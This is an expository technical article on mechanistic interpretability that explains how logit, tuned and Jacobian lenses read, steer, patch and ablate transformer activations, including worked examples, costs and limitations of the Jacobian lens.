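# Using one linear map per layer to read, steer, patch and ablate model activations

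## Activations, directions and linear maps in a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Along the way, it computes many long lists of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Many of its methods treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a concept such as *Paris* or *spider* as a direction in that space. Given the direction, a researcher can measure how far an activation extends along it. The researcher can also edit the activation by moving it along the direction, replacing its component in that direction with a different value, or removing that component.

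The directions can come from many sources. One is a single matrix for each layer, which supplies a direction for every entry in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the main current example, the Jacobian lens. Each of its matrices describes the average effect of small changes at one layer on the model's final state.

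### From text to next-token probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers, which begin by splitting their input into tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. The split differs from model to model, and a single word often becomes several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Many words and most phrases have no token of their own, so a method that assigns one direction to each token gives them no direction of their own.

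The model looks up a vector for each token. From there on it holds one vector at each token position and revises it layer by layer. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

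h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. From here on, "activation" means the residual stream at one layer and one token position, unless another component is named.

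The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers add to it, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it. In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so an edit at one position can change the computation there and at later positions, but not at earlier ones.

After the last layer, the model normalises the activation vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard length, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and each row has as many entries as the activation. The multiplication takes the dot product of the activation with each row, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. Each dot product is the logit of that row's token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each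 one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

W_U is a linear map, meaning that its output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of its outputs for each. Normalisation interferes with this linearity, but rescaling a whole vector doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Attention and MLPs both contain nonlinear steps, and what a layer does with one part of the vector depends on the rest of it, so a single matrix can only approximate the layers between, say, layer 20 and the output. Such a matrix is still convenient because its product with W_U has one row per token, which gives every token its own direction at layer 20, just as W_U does at the output.

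### Concepts as directions

The idea that a direction can represent a concept is older than the transformer. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the standard example from work on word vectors, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen". This suggests that the difference encodes gender.

For language models, the general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes two requirements in the hypothesis. The dot product of the activation with the direction should approximately measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Reading activations relies on the first requirement, and editing them relies on the second.

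The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept and treats an activation as approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak form, which covers only some concepts, has good support, because simple linear classifiers recover a wide range of properties from activations and adding a single vector can shift behaviour in a chosen way. Barez and colleagues argue against the strong form by listing representations that depend on nonlinear transformations and features that extend over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. This seems right, and the same limit applies to every method that works with directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

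### More directions than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Language models have activations a few thousand entries wide, but their vocabularies often exceed fifty thousand tokens, and there are also concepts that no single token names. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model uses far more than d directions by letting them be only nearly perpendicular.

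When there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. Overlap between two directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which equals the dot product for vectors of length 1. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the known result that among n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, at least one pair must overlap by √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. This bound approaches 1/√d as n grows, and is about 0.015 for 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. They then measured the rows of the output matrices in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with sizes from around 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, as predicted for nearly perpendicular vectors.

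Overlaps this small do little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the condition exact. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept vectors a_j, each multiplied by a strength z_j, and a researcher reads concept i by taking the dot product with a vector b_i. The result is

z_1(b_i · a_1) + z_2(b_i · a_2) + … + z_m(b_i · a_m)

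Every term except the one for concept i is interference. If at most k concepts are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and every unwanted dot product stays below ε/k, then the total interference stays below ε. Garg and colleagues build on this to prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m concepts that a linear readout can recover, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the width of the activation. A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, and they show that most of this gap is unavoidable.

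*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the network's nonlinear layer as filtering out the interference that overlapping vectors produce, but a researcher's plain dot product has no such filter.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. It rests mainly on the observation that individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which can happen even in a network with more dimensions than it needs. Directions that come from a vocabulary, however, must overlap if there are more tokens than dimensions, because the rows of any per-layer matrix then cannot all be perpendicular. Gurnee and colleagues point out that an activation can then be decomposed into such vectors in many ways, and algebra alone gives no reason to prefer one. Because the directions overlap, an edit along one also moves the activation along others, which is one way that edits do damage.

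### An example in three dimensions

A small case makes the overlap easy to follow. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Jacobian lens, uses the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Researchers call this a two-hop prompt, because completing it correctly requires an intermediate step, *spider*, that the prompt never names. Imagine that a model working on such a prompt has activations with three entries instead of several thousand, and that at some layer the activation is

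h = (2.3, 0.4, 5)

Let v_s = (1, 0, 0) be the direction for *spider* and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) the direction for *ant*. Both have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, 0.6. Two random directions in a real model would have a cosine much closer to 0, but related concepts can have similar directions. The third entry of h, which is 5, represents everything else in the activation, and both concept vectors are 0 in that entry.

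The reading for *spider* is h · v_s = 2.3, and the reading for *ant* is h · v_t = 2.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.70. The *ant* reading overstates how much *ant* is in h, which is exactly 2v_s + 0.5v_t + (0, 0, 5) and so contains four times as much *spider* as *ant*. Only 0.5 of the 1.70 comes from *ant*. The other 1.2 comes from *spider*, because the two directions overlap (2 × 0.6). The same overlap adds only 0.3 to the *spider* reading (0.5 × 0.6).

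### Four operations on an activation

The table defines the basic operations for a concept vector v of length 1. The researcher chooses the strength α, and c is a value taken from elsewhere, usually from a run of the model on a different prompt.

| Operation | What the researcher does | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | measures the activation along v | h · v | Is the information present? |
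| Steer | adds a multiple of v | h + αv | Is changing it enough to change behaviour? |
| Patch | replaces the component along v with another value | h + (c − h · v)v | Which value does the model use? |
| Ablate | removes the component along v | h − (h · v)v | Does the model need it? |

Steering shifts the reading by α, patching sets it to c, and ablation sets it to zero. All three leave the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. Ablation is therefore a patch with c = 0. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes patching and ablation as a single operation that forces an internal quantity to a new value, holds the other causes fixed, and compares the outputs.

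A patch can also replace the whole activation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome", and substitutes the saved activation at the matching layer and position. If the model now predicts "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

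Unlike the edits, reading doesn't change the model's run. Zhang and colleagues warn that a classifier may decode a property from activations with high accuracy even when the model doesn't use that property. Edits provide causal evidence, but of more than one kind. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes components that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from components that are necessary to maintain it, and uses a toy circuit to show that neither implies the other. If a model has two redundant routes to the same answer, disabling either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who only disables one route at a time would conclude that neither matters. But in a run where both routes fail, repairing either one restores the answer.

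### Measuring the change in the output

Three measures of an edit's effect recur. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the logit difference as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities before an edit, P, with those after it, Q, by summing P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all tokens x. It is zero when the two are identical. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a real text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

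When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Model components add to logits more or less directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead when an edit simply breaks the model. Such an edit pushes the model's probabilities towards uniform, which lowers the original answer's logit relative to the new one's and can look like a partial success. Measuring perplexity on unrelated text would reveal the damage.

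## How one matrix per layer is computed

A per-layer map replaces all the layers between an activation and the output with one matrix. Three choices of matrix are common. The logit lens uses the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to reproduce the model's predictions, and the Jacobian lens uses an average of the model's derivatives. In each case, the result then goes through the model's final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, W_U.

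### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the last steps of the model to an activation from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

This sets everything that the later layers would add to h to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why this can go wrong. These additions may be far from zero on average, so the lens leaves out a constant that the model relies on. The way activations vary also drifts from layer to layer, so a direction that W_U associates with one word may have a different role at layer 10.

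The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on BLOOM and OPT-125M its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's token probabilities over many texts and found that, at most layers, their KL divergence from the model's own averages was around 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the divergence between the averages of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits.

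### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer l:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Each layer's map is affine, meaning that it consists of a matrix plus a constant. Training starts from the identity matrix with a constant of zero and adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. W_U stays fixed, so each learned matrix has only d × d entries, where d is the width of the activation. Training a full set of maps takes 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. The lens's predictions have much lower perplexity than the logit lens's and far less bias. A map trained for one layer works only modestly worse on nearby layers, which suggests that activations mostly change gradually from layer to layer.

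The tuned lens's training objective rewards using anything in h that helps predict the output, even if the model has not yet computed that output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an extreme case in the early layers, where the trained matrix was almost the identity and nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from b_l, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in those layers only because it had learned which tokens are likely in general.

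### An ancestor: one Jacobian per relation

Derivatives offer a way to get a matrix without training it. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, computed Jacobians for 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", and let o be the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". If F is the function that turns s into o, then near a particular activation s_0

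F(s) ≈ F(s_0) + W(s − s_0) = Ws + b

where W is the Jacobian at s_0 and b = F(s_0) − Ws_0. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation. The resulting map underestimated how far o moves, so they multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for the model GPT-J.

For almost half of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's in over 60% of cases. A linear regression trained on the same number of examples did worse. For some relations, every linear method tested did poorly. On company CEOs, for example, none matched the model in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

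They used the same maps for decoding and editing. In one decoding test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and GPT-J then completed the statement a third time. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%. For editing, they used the map's inverse. To get "guitar" instead of "trumpet", they took the final activation o′ that the model computes for a guitarist and added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s. An exact inverse magnifies the directions in which W is weakest, so they used an approximate inverse that ignores those directions.

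### The averaged Jacobian

The Jacobian lens extends this idea from one relation to text in general. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation h_l,t at layer l and position t. At each position t′ ≥ t, the final activation moves by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ

The bracket is a d × d Jacobian, and it differs for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of them:

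J_l = mean over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)), and the lens vector for a token is that token's row of W_U J_l. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from how it uses the concept in one particular prompt.

This method is closely related to the logit lens. Because each layer adds its output F(h) to h, the layer's derivative is the identity matrix plus the derivative of F. When t′ = t, the Jacobian is a product of these factors, one per layer, so it equals the identity plus corrections. The two lenses converge when few layers remain, because there are fewer corrections. When t′ is later than t, the Jacobian has no identity term, because only attention can carry a change from position t to position t′.

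| Map | Applied to the activation | Where the numbers come from | Data in the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | no fitting | none |
| Tuned lens | A_l h + b_l | training to match the model's output | about 65 million tokens |
| Relation map | βWs + b | mean Jacobian for one relation | 8 examples per relation |
| Jacobian lens | J_l h | mean Jacobian over general text | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens |

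### The procedure and its cost

Automatic differentiation works backwards from an output. One backward pass takes a single number computed by the model and finds its derivative with respect to every earlier activation. The published pseudocode uses this as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations at all layers and positions.
2. Take coordinate i of the final activation, sum it over all positions, and run a backward pass. This gives its derivative with respect to every h_l,t.
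3. For each layer, average these derivatives over the source positions t. The result is row i of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates, then average the matrices over all prompts.

The pseudocode sums over the later positions t′, whereas the formula averages over them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines the estimator as a sum. If all sequences have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor (64.5 for 128 positions), which the normalisation removes.

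Each backward pass covers all layers, so computing the matrices takes d passes per prompt. The blog post *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured this on gpt2-medium, where d is 1,024. For the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, d is 5,120, so each matrix has about 26 million entries and 1,000 prompts require about 5.1 million passes, although a GPU can run many at once. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) computed the matrices for all 63 source layers of that model in about three hours.

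Gurnee and colleagues computed their matrices using 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a corpus resembling pretraining data, but 10 sequences were enough for their lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding known intermediate concepts. More data helped modestly, and changing the mix of text brought no meaningful improvement. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, describes a replication with 25 prompts. The reviewer also tried the method on a 397-billion-parameter model, where four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. A Hugging Face folder titled *Jacobian Lens* has precomputed matrices for several open models.

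Mistakes in the procedure can be hard to notice. In the documentation of *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, "layer l" means the activation leaving that layer. Using the activation entering it instead gives the neighbouring layer's matrix, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one and produced plausible readouts. Setting J_l to the identity is a useful check because the result must match the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a blog post about GPT-2, reports a difference of exactly zero on this check.

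### Variants

Gurnee and colleagues varied several parts of the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, and found fairly similar results throughout.

- **Target layer.** Their default for Sonnet 4.5 leaves out the last layer and takes derivatives of the penultimate activation. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction.
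- **Attention.** A change in h can alter which positions later layers attend to as well as what they copy from those positions. Freezing the attention patterns keeps only the copying. This variant can give directions with a larger causal effect.
- **Positions.** The average can cover only the present position (t′ = t) or only later ones (t′ > t).
- **Aggregation.** Some individual Jacobians are very large, so a median is an alternative to the mean. The mean with the penultimate target did slightly better at finding intermediate concepts.

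*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from including the effect on later tokens, because versions restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens. Later tokens can matter because a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve *basketball* long before it needs the word.

### What averaging keeps and loses

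The mean of many matrices may not resemble any of them. If adding a vector pushes the final activation one way in half of contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the mean effect can be zero even when each individual effect is strong. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared individual and mean Jacobians in four open models and found that the singular values of the mean, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions, can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

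They also show exactly what survives. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J_l v is the product of three quantities:

length of J_l v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the response to a small change along v, before any cancellation. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within a context, and the context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of this remainder left after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic has roughly the same effect for many tokens, so its lag coherence is high. Word type changes from one token to the next, so its effects tend to cancel. A concept has low context coherence if its effect depends on instructions such as "today is opposite day".

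The formula is an identity that holds for any model, so Ostrow and colleagues ran experiments to test whether it is informative. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables and changed how long each variable persisted, how fast it moved or how much its meaning depended on context. The Jacobian lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. In the four open models, the lens's directions were more coherent than random ones, although this test used one dataset and one layer per model. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants that weight the later positions by a wave before averaging, which picks out information that changes quickly, such as syntax.

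None of the three quantities depends on how much activations vary along v, so a direction can be prominent in J_l whether it accounts for almost none of the variation in the activations or nearly all of it.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* describes a "detached Jacobian", a matrix computed for one prompt by freezing the nonlinear terms at the values they take on that prompt. It reconstructs the model's output for that prompt almost exactly, but each new prompt needs its own matrix. The Jacobian lens uses one set of directions for all inputs, which makes it less accurate on any single prompt.

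### The missing constant

The relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues had the form Ws + b, but the Jacobian lens drops b. To see the effect, suppose a model's activations are single numbers close to 3, and its remaining layers square the activation h. The derivative of h² is 2h, so J is about 6. For h = 3 the true output is 9, but Jh is about 18. The Taylor expansion around 3 is 9 + 6(h − 3), or 6h − 9, and the lens omits the −9. J_l h therefore shows what h would contribute if the average effect of a small change held all the way from zero to h, which is different from a Taylor approximation of the final activation around a typical activation.

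In a real model the constant is a vector, so leaving it out changes the direction of the result as well as its size. One reason to leave it out anyway is that it adds the same tokens to every readout, but activations at a layer also share a common average, which favours certain tokens in every readout when multiplied by J_l.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect J_l to linear regression. The affine map from h to y with the smallest mean squared error has slope W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹ and constant E[y] − W* E[h], where y is the final activation averaged over the present and later positions. If h is Gaussian, the average derivative equals W* by Stein's lemma, and the Jacobian lens is this affine map without its constant. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger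 than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a term for the resulting error, and found that it shrank on Qwen3-8B as the source layer approached the output.

The derivation treats the final activation as a function of h alone, but in a transformer it also depends on activations at other positions, which correlate with h. The two methods therefore also differ in that a regression attributes part of those activations' influence to h, while a derivative holds them fixed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes a related argument for derivatives. When an activation contains *basketball*, a regression also captures the associations that later layers usually compute from it. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that processing, so the derivative stays closer to what the activation contains now.

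One weakness of derivatives is that they describe changes in every direction, including those in which real activations never vary. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) splits the average Jacobian into a part that acts along the surface where real activations lie and a part that depends on the model's behaviour away from that surface. Two models could therefore give the same output for every activation that occurs in practice and still have different Jacobian lenses.

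### Loss of signal with distance

The more layers a map spans, the more the individual Jacobians differ and the more they cancel when averaged. Wang and Reid measured this with the size of the mean Jacobian J_l divided by √d, which is 1 for the identity matrix. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs through its layers four times, this value was 1.24 one layer before the target but only 0.13 to 0.3 when the source and target were more than one full run apart.

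Wang and Reid then looked at Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer in this respect, with a source layer in the middle of the model and a target 39 layers later. The score was 0.46, and the lens's top token matched the model's final top token only 2% of the time, so the map is nearly useless by these measures. They also ran the two-hop prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", whose intermediate step is *Italy*. *Italy* was the top-ranked concept in the readout, even though the mapped activation had a cosine of only 0.19 with the real one at the target.

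Their explanation is that a few directions have consistent effects across prompts and survive the averaging, which cancels almost everything else. This fits the formula of Ostrow and colleagues, in which low coherence removes most directions and leaves a few. The explanation also means that agreement with the model's output is a poor test of whether a Jacobian lens works. Wang and Reid instead require that a known concept rank far above chance and that its lens vector support a causal edit. The first requirement is lenient, since a random token would rank around the middle of a vocabulary of about 250,000, so most of the evidence comes from the second. The *Italy* example shows that a concept can survive 39 layers, but it is a single riddle and doesn't show how often this happens.

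### Why the size of J_l means nothing by itself

A score of 0.46 is hard to interpret for another reason. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so the stream's overall scale makes no difference to what the layer computes. One can therefore construct a network whose activation at each layer l is a_l h_l, for any positive numbers a_l, and which still computes the same function. The layers' outputs only need matching adjustments. In the new network, the matrix becomes

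new J_l = (a_final / a_l) J_l

Suppose the new network doubles the residual stream from layer 20 onwards. The matrix for layer 19 maps an unchanged activation to a doubled one, so its entries double. The matrix for layer 20 stays the same because its source and target activations both double. When Mazaheri tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian was multiplied by 2.0000 at layer 19 and by 1.0000 at layer 20, while no logit changed by more than 0.000014.

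The factors have to differ between layers, because rescaling every layer equally leaves J_l unchanged. A standard transformer has no adjustable scale on the path that carries the residual stream forward, so the rescaled network has a slightly different architecture. Mazaheri acknowledges this, but the argument still holds because it requires only two networks with identical behaviour and different matrices.

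The size of J_l is therefore not evidence that one layer influences the output more than another. Rescaling doesn't change the readout, because the activation grows by a_l while the matrix shrinks by the same factor, and the final normalisation removes the remaining factor a_final. The directions of the lens vectors don't change either. A tuned lens needs refitting after a rescaling because its constant b_l doesn't grow with the activation.

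### Which pairs of positions dominate

The average that defines J_l covers thousands of pairs of positions per prompt, and some pairs contribute much more than others. Yan and colleagues define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian and measured it in Qwen3-8B. Total energy fell with depth, but Mazaheri's argument implies that scaling the layers differently could produce or remove that trend. Rescaling multiplies the energy of every pair in a layer by the same factor, so the distribution of energy within a layer is more reliable evidence.

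Within each layer, a small minority of the pairs of source and target positions held most of the energy, and this concentration was stronger in later layers. The high-energy pairs formed two patterns. In one, the source and target were the same position or close together, which reflects preparation for the next few tokens. In the other, one position influenced many later positions or was influenced by many earlier ones.

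Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from subsets of the pairs. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens, and averaged the counts over six tasks. The average was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20% of pairs by energy, 22.0 with the top 10%, and 16.5 with the top 1%. The gains came largely from tasks such as multilingual prompts, where the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4 with the top 20%. Filtering did not raise the count on multi-hop questions like the *Italy* riddle.

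Using only pairs with t′ = t gave 17.1, and leaving those pairs out gave 15.0. On this model and measure, using the present position alone nearly matches the full average. This seems to conflict with the view that later tokens explain most of the lens's advantage, though the evidence for that view comes from a different model and measure.

### Early layers and looped models

Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobian-lens readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, where the lens vectors occupy only a small part of the activation space. One explanation is that the approximation fails in these layers. They are furthest from the output, so cancellation is strongest, and Yan and colleagues also find the largest errors from nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations there. The other possibility is that these layers don't yet represent the concepts being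 read out.

Mazaheri provides some evidence for the second explanation from a test that doesn't use the lens. Qwen3.6-27B had to identify the language of a passage and look up the matching symbol in a table. Mazaheri replaced the activation at the position where the model answers with one from a passage in another language. Replacements up to layer 33 of 64 did not make the model choose the other language's symbol, and the effect was first detectable at layer 36. So in the early layers, information that the model could use after such a replacement was largely missing from that position. It may have been present at other positions, which the test didn't examine.

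In looped models, which reuse the same layers several times, the lens fails in a way that distance can't explain. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid treated each use of a layer as a separate layer, for a total of 192, and computed the lens as usual. When they aimed it at the final output, the lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. The map preserved *Italy* within a loop but not from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third, even though the mapped activation had a cosine of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real one. In Qwen, *Italy* was preserved at a cosine of just 0.19.

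Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which scores the model's prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop must therefore convert its results into a form that W_U can read, and the next loop converts them back through nonlinear steps that an average derivative doesn't capture. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers 16 times without this training at intermediate steps and has no comparable boundary, but its maps still fail beyond about two repetitions.

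The fix in both cases is to take the derivatives of a nearer target. Wang and Reid computed a separate set of matrices for the end of each loop in Ouro and each repetition in Huginn. With these matrices, Ouro's readouts showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards, where the lens computed for the final output had found only punctuation.

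## Reading: what a linear readout shows about an activation

A linear readout compares an activation with one or more fixed vectors and converts the result into a form a person can interpret. The vectors can come from a per-layer matrix or from training on labelled examples. Four kinds of readout are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same activation.

| Readout | Input | Output | Supervision |
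|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked token list | an activation | a score for every vocabulary token | none beyond the text behind J_l |
| Score on one lens vector | an activation and a token of interest | one number | the researcher's choice of token |
| Sparse decomposition | an activation and a limit k | up to k tokens with non-negative weights | the researcher's choice of k |
| Linear probe | an activation | a class or a number | labelled activations |

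### Ranked lists and single scores

The basic output of the Jacobian lens is a ranked list of tokens, which the researcher gets by computing softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)) and sorting the results. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits. Halfway through "crookedly", *orange* was the top token over a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top token became "edly", the rest of the word. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top token for Claude Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

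The choice of matrix affects what the list contains. On a two-hop prompt with the answer *red*, the Jacobian lens returned *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* as depth increased. The logit lens also found *Mars* and *red*, but returned fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the model. The tuned lens ranked *red* first from 38% of the depth onwards, because it is trained to predict the output. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the differences. They also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

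A researcher who knows which concept to look for can skip the list and compute the dot product of h with the lens vector for that concept's token. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is easier to compare across positions. Either way, the score includes contributions from overlapping concepts. In the three-dimensional example, where h = (2.3, 0.4, 5), *ant* scored 1.70, and 1.2 of that came from *spider*.

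### Sparse decomposition

A sparse decomposition is meant to remove this double counting. It approximates h by a weighted sum of at most k lens vectors, with no negative weights. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that, at each step, adds the vector with the largest dot product with the unexplained part of h and then adjusts all the weights.

In the example, the algorithm first picks *spider* with a weight of 2.3. The remainder, (0, 0.4, 5), still overlaps with *ant*, so the algorithm adds *ant* and adjusts the weights to the correct values, 2 and 0.5.

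The result depends on which other vectors are available. Suppose the vocabulary also contains *insect*, with the direction (0.96, 0.28, 0). Its dot product with h is 2.32, so *insect* now ranks first, even though h was built only from *spider*, *ant* and the unrelated third entry. The algorithm picks *insect* first and *spider* second, gives them final weights of 1.43 and 0.93, and leaves out *ant*. Both decompositions use two vectors and fit h equally well, so sparsity alone is no reason to prefer either one. Large overlaps occur in practice. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri found an average cosine of 0.50 between the lens vectors of 20 language names.

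### J-space

For a given layer and k, J-space is the set of all non-negative weighted sums of k lens vectors. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, which for two vectors is the flat wedge between them. J-space is the union of all these cones. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹¹⁰ choices, so gradient pursuit can only approximate the best one.

J-space is not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each member. Adding two points in J-space can require up to 2k lens vectors, and taking a negative requires negative weights. Without these restrictions the definition would be useless, because the lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream and every activation would qualify. (The formal definition in the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues describes cones, but its formula projects onto spans, which allow negative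 weights.)

An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to it, and its non-J-space component is the activation minus that point. In the example with *spider* and *ant*, the J-space component for k = 2 is (2.3, 0.4, 0), which accounts for 18% of the squared length of h.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much J-space holds in Sonnet 4.5 by adding lens vectors until the next one improved the fit less than adding a vector did in a control set of random directions. The number of vectors at that point was near zero in the first third of the layers and had a median of about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the share of activation variance explained was never more than 10 percentage points above the control's. Most activation variance therefore lies outside J-space. Similarly, few of the features that sparse autoencoders learn from activations align with J-space,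 and the rest are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping.

Many lens vectors can be active together because the model represents one broad category, so 25 active vectors are not necessarily 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were among the top 25 tokens at any given comma, counting a word as present if it appeared at any workspace layer. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was among the top tokens within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The value of k is also partly a convention, and Gurnee and colleagues use different values in different experiments.

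### The workspace layers

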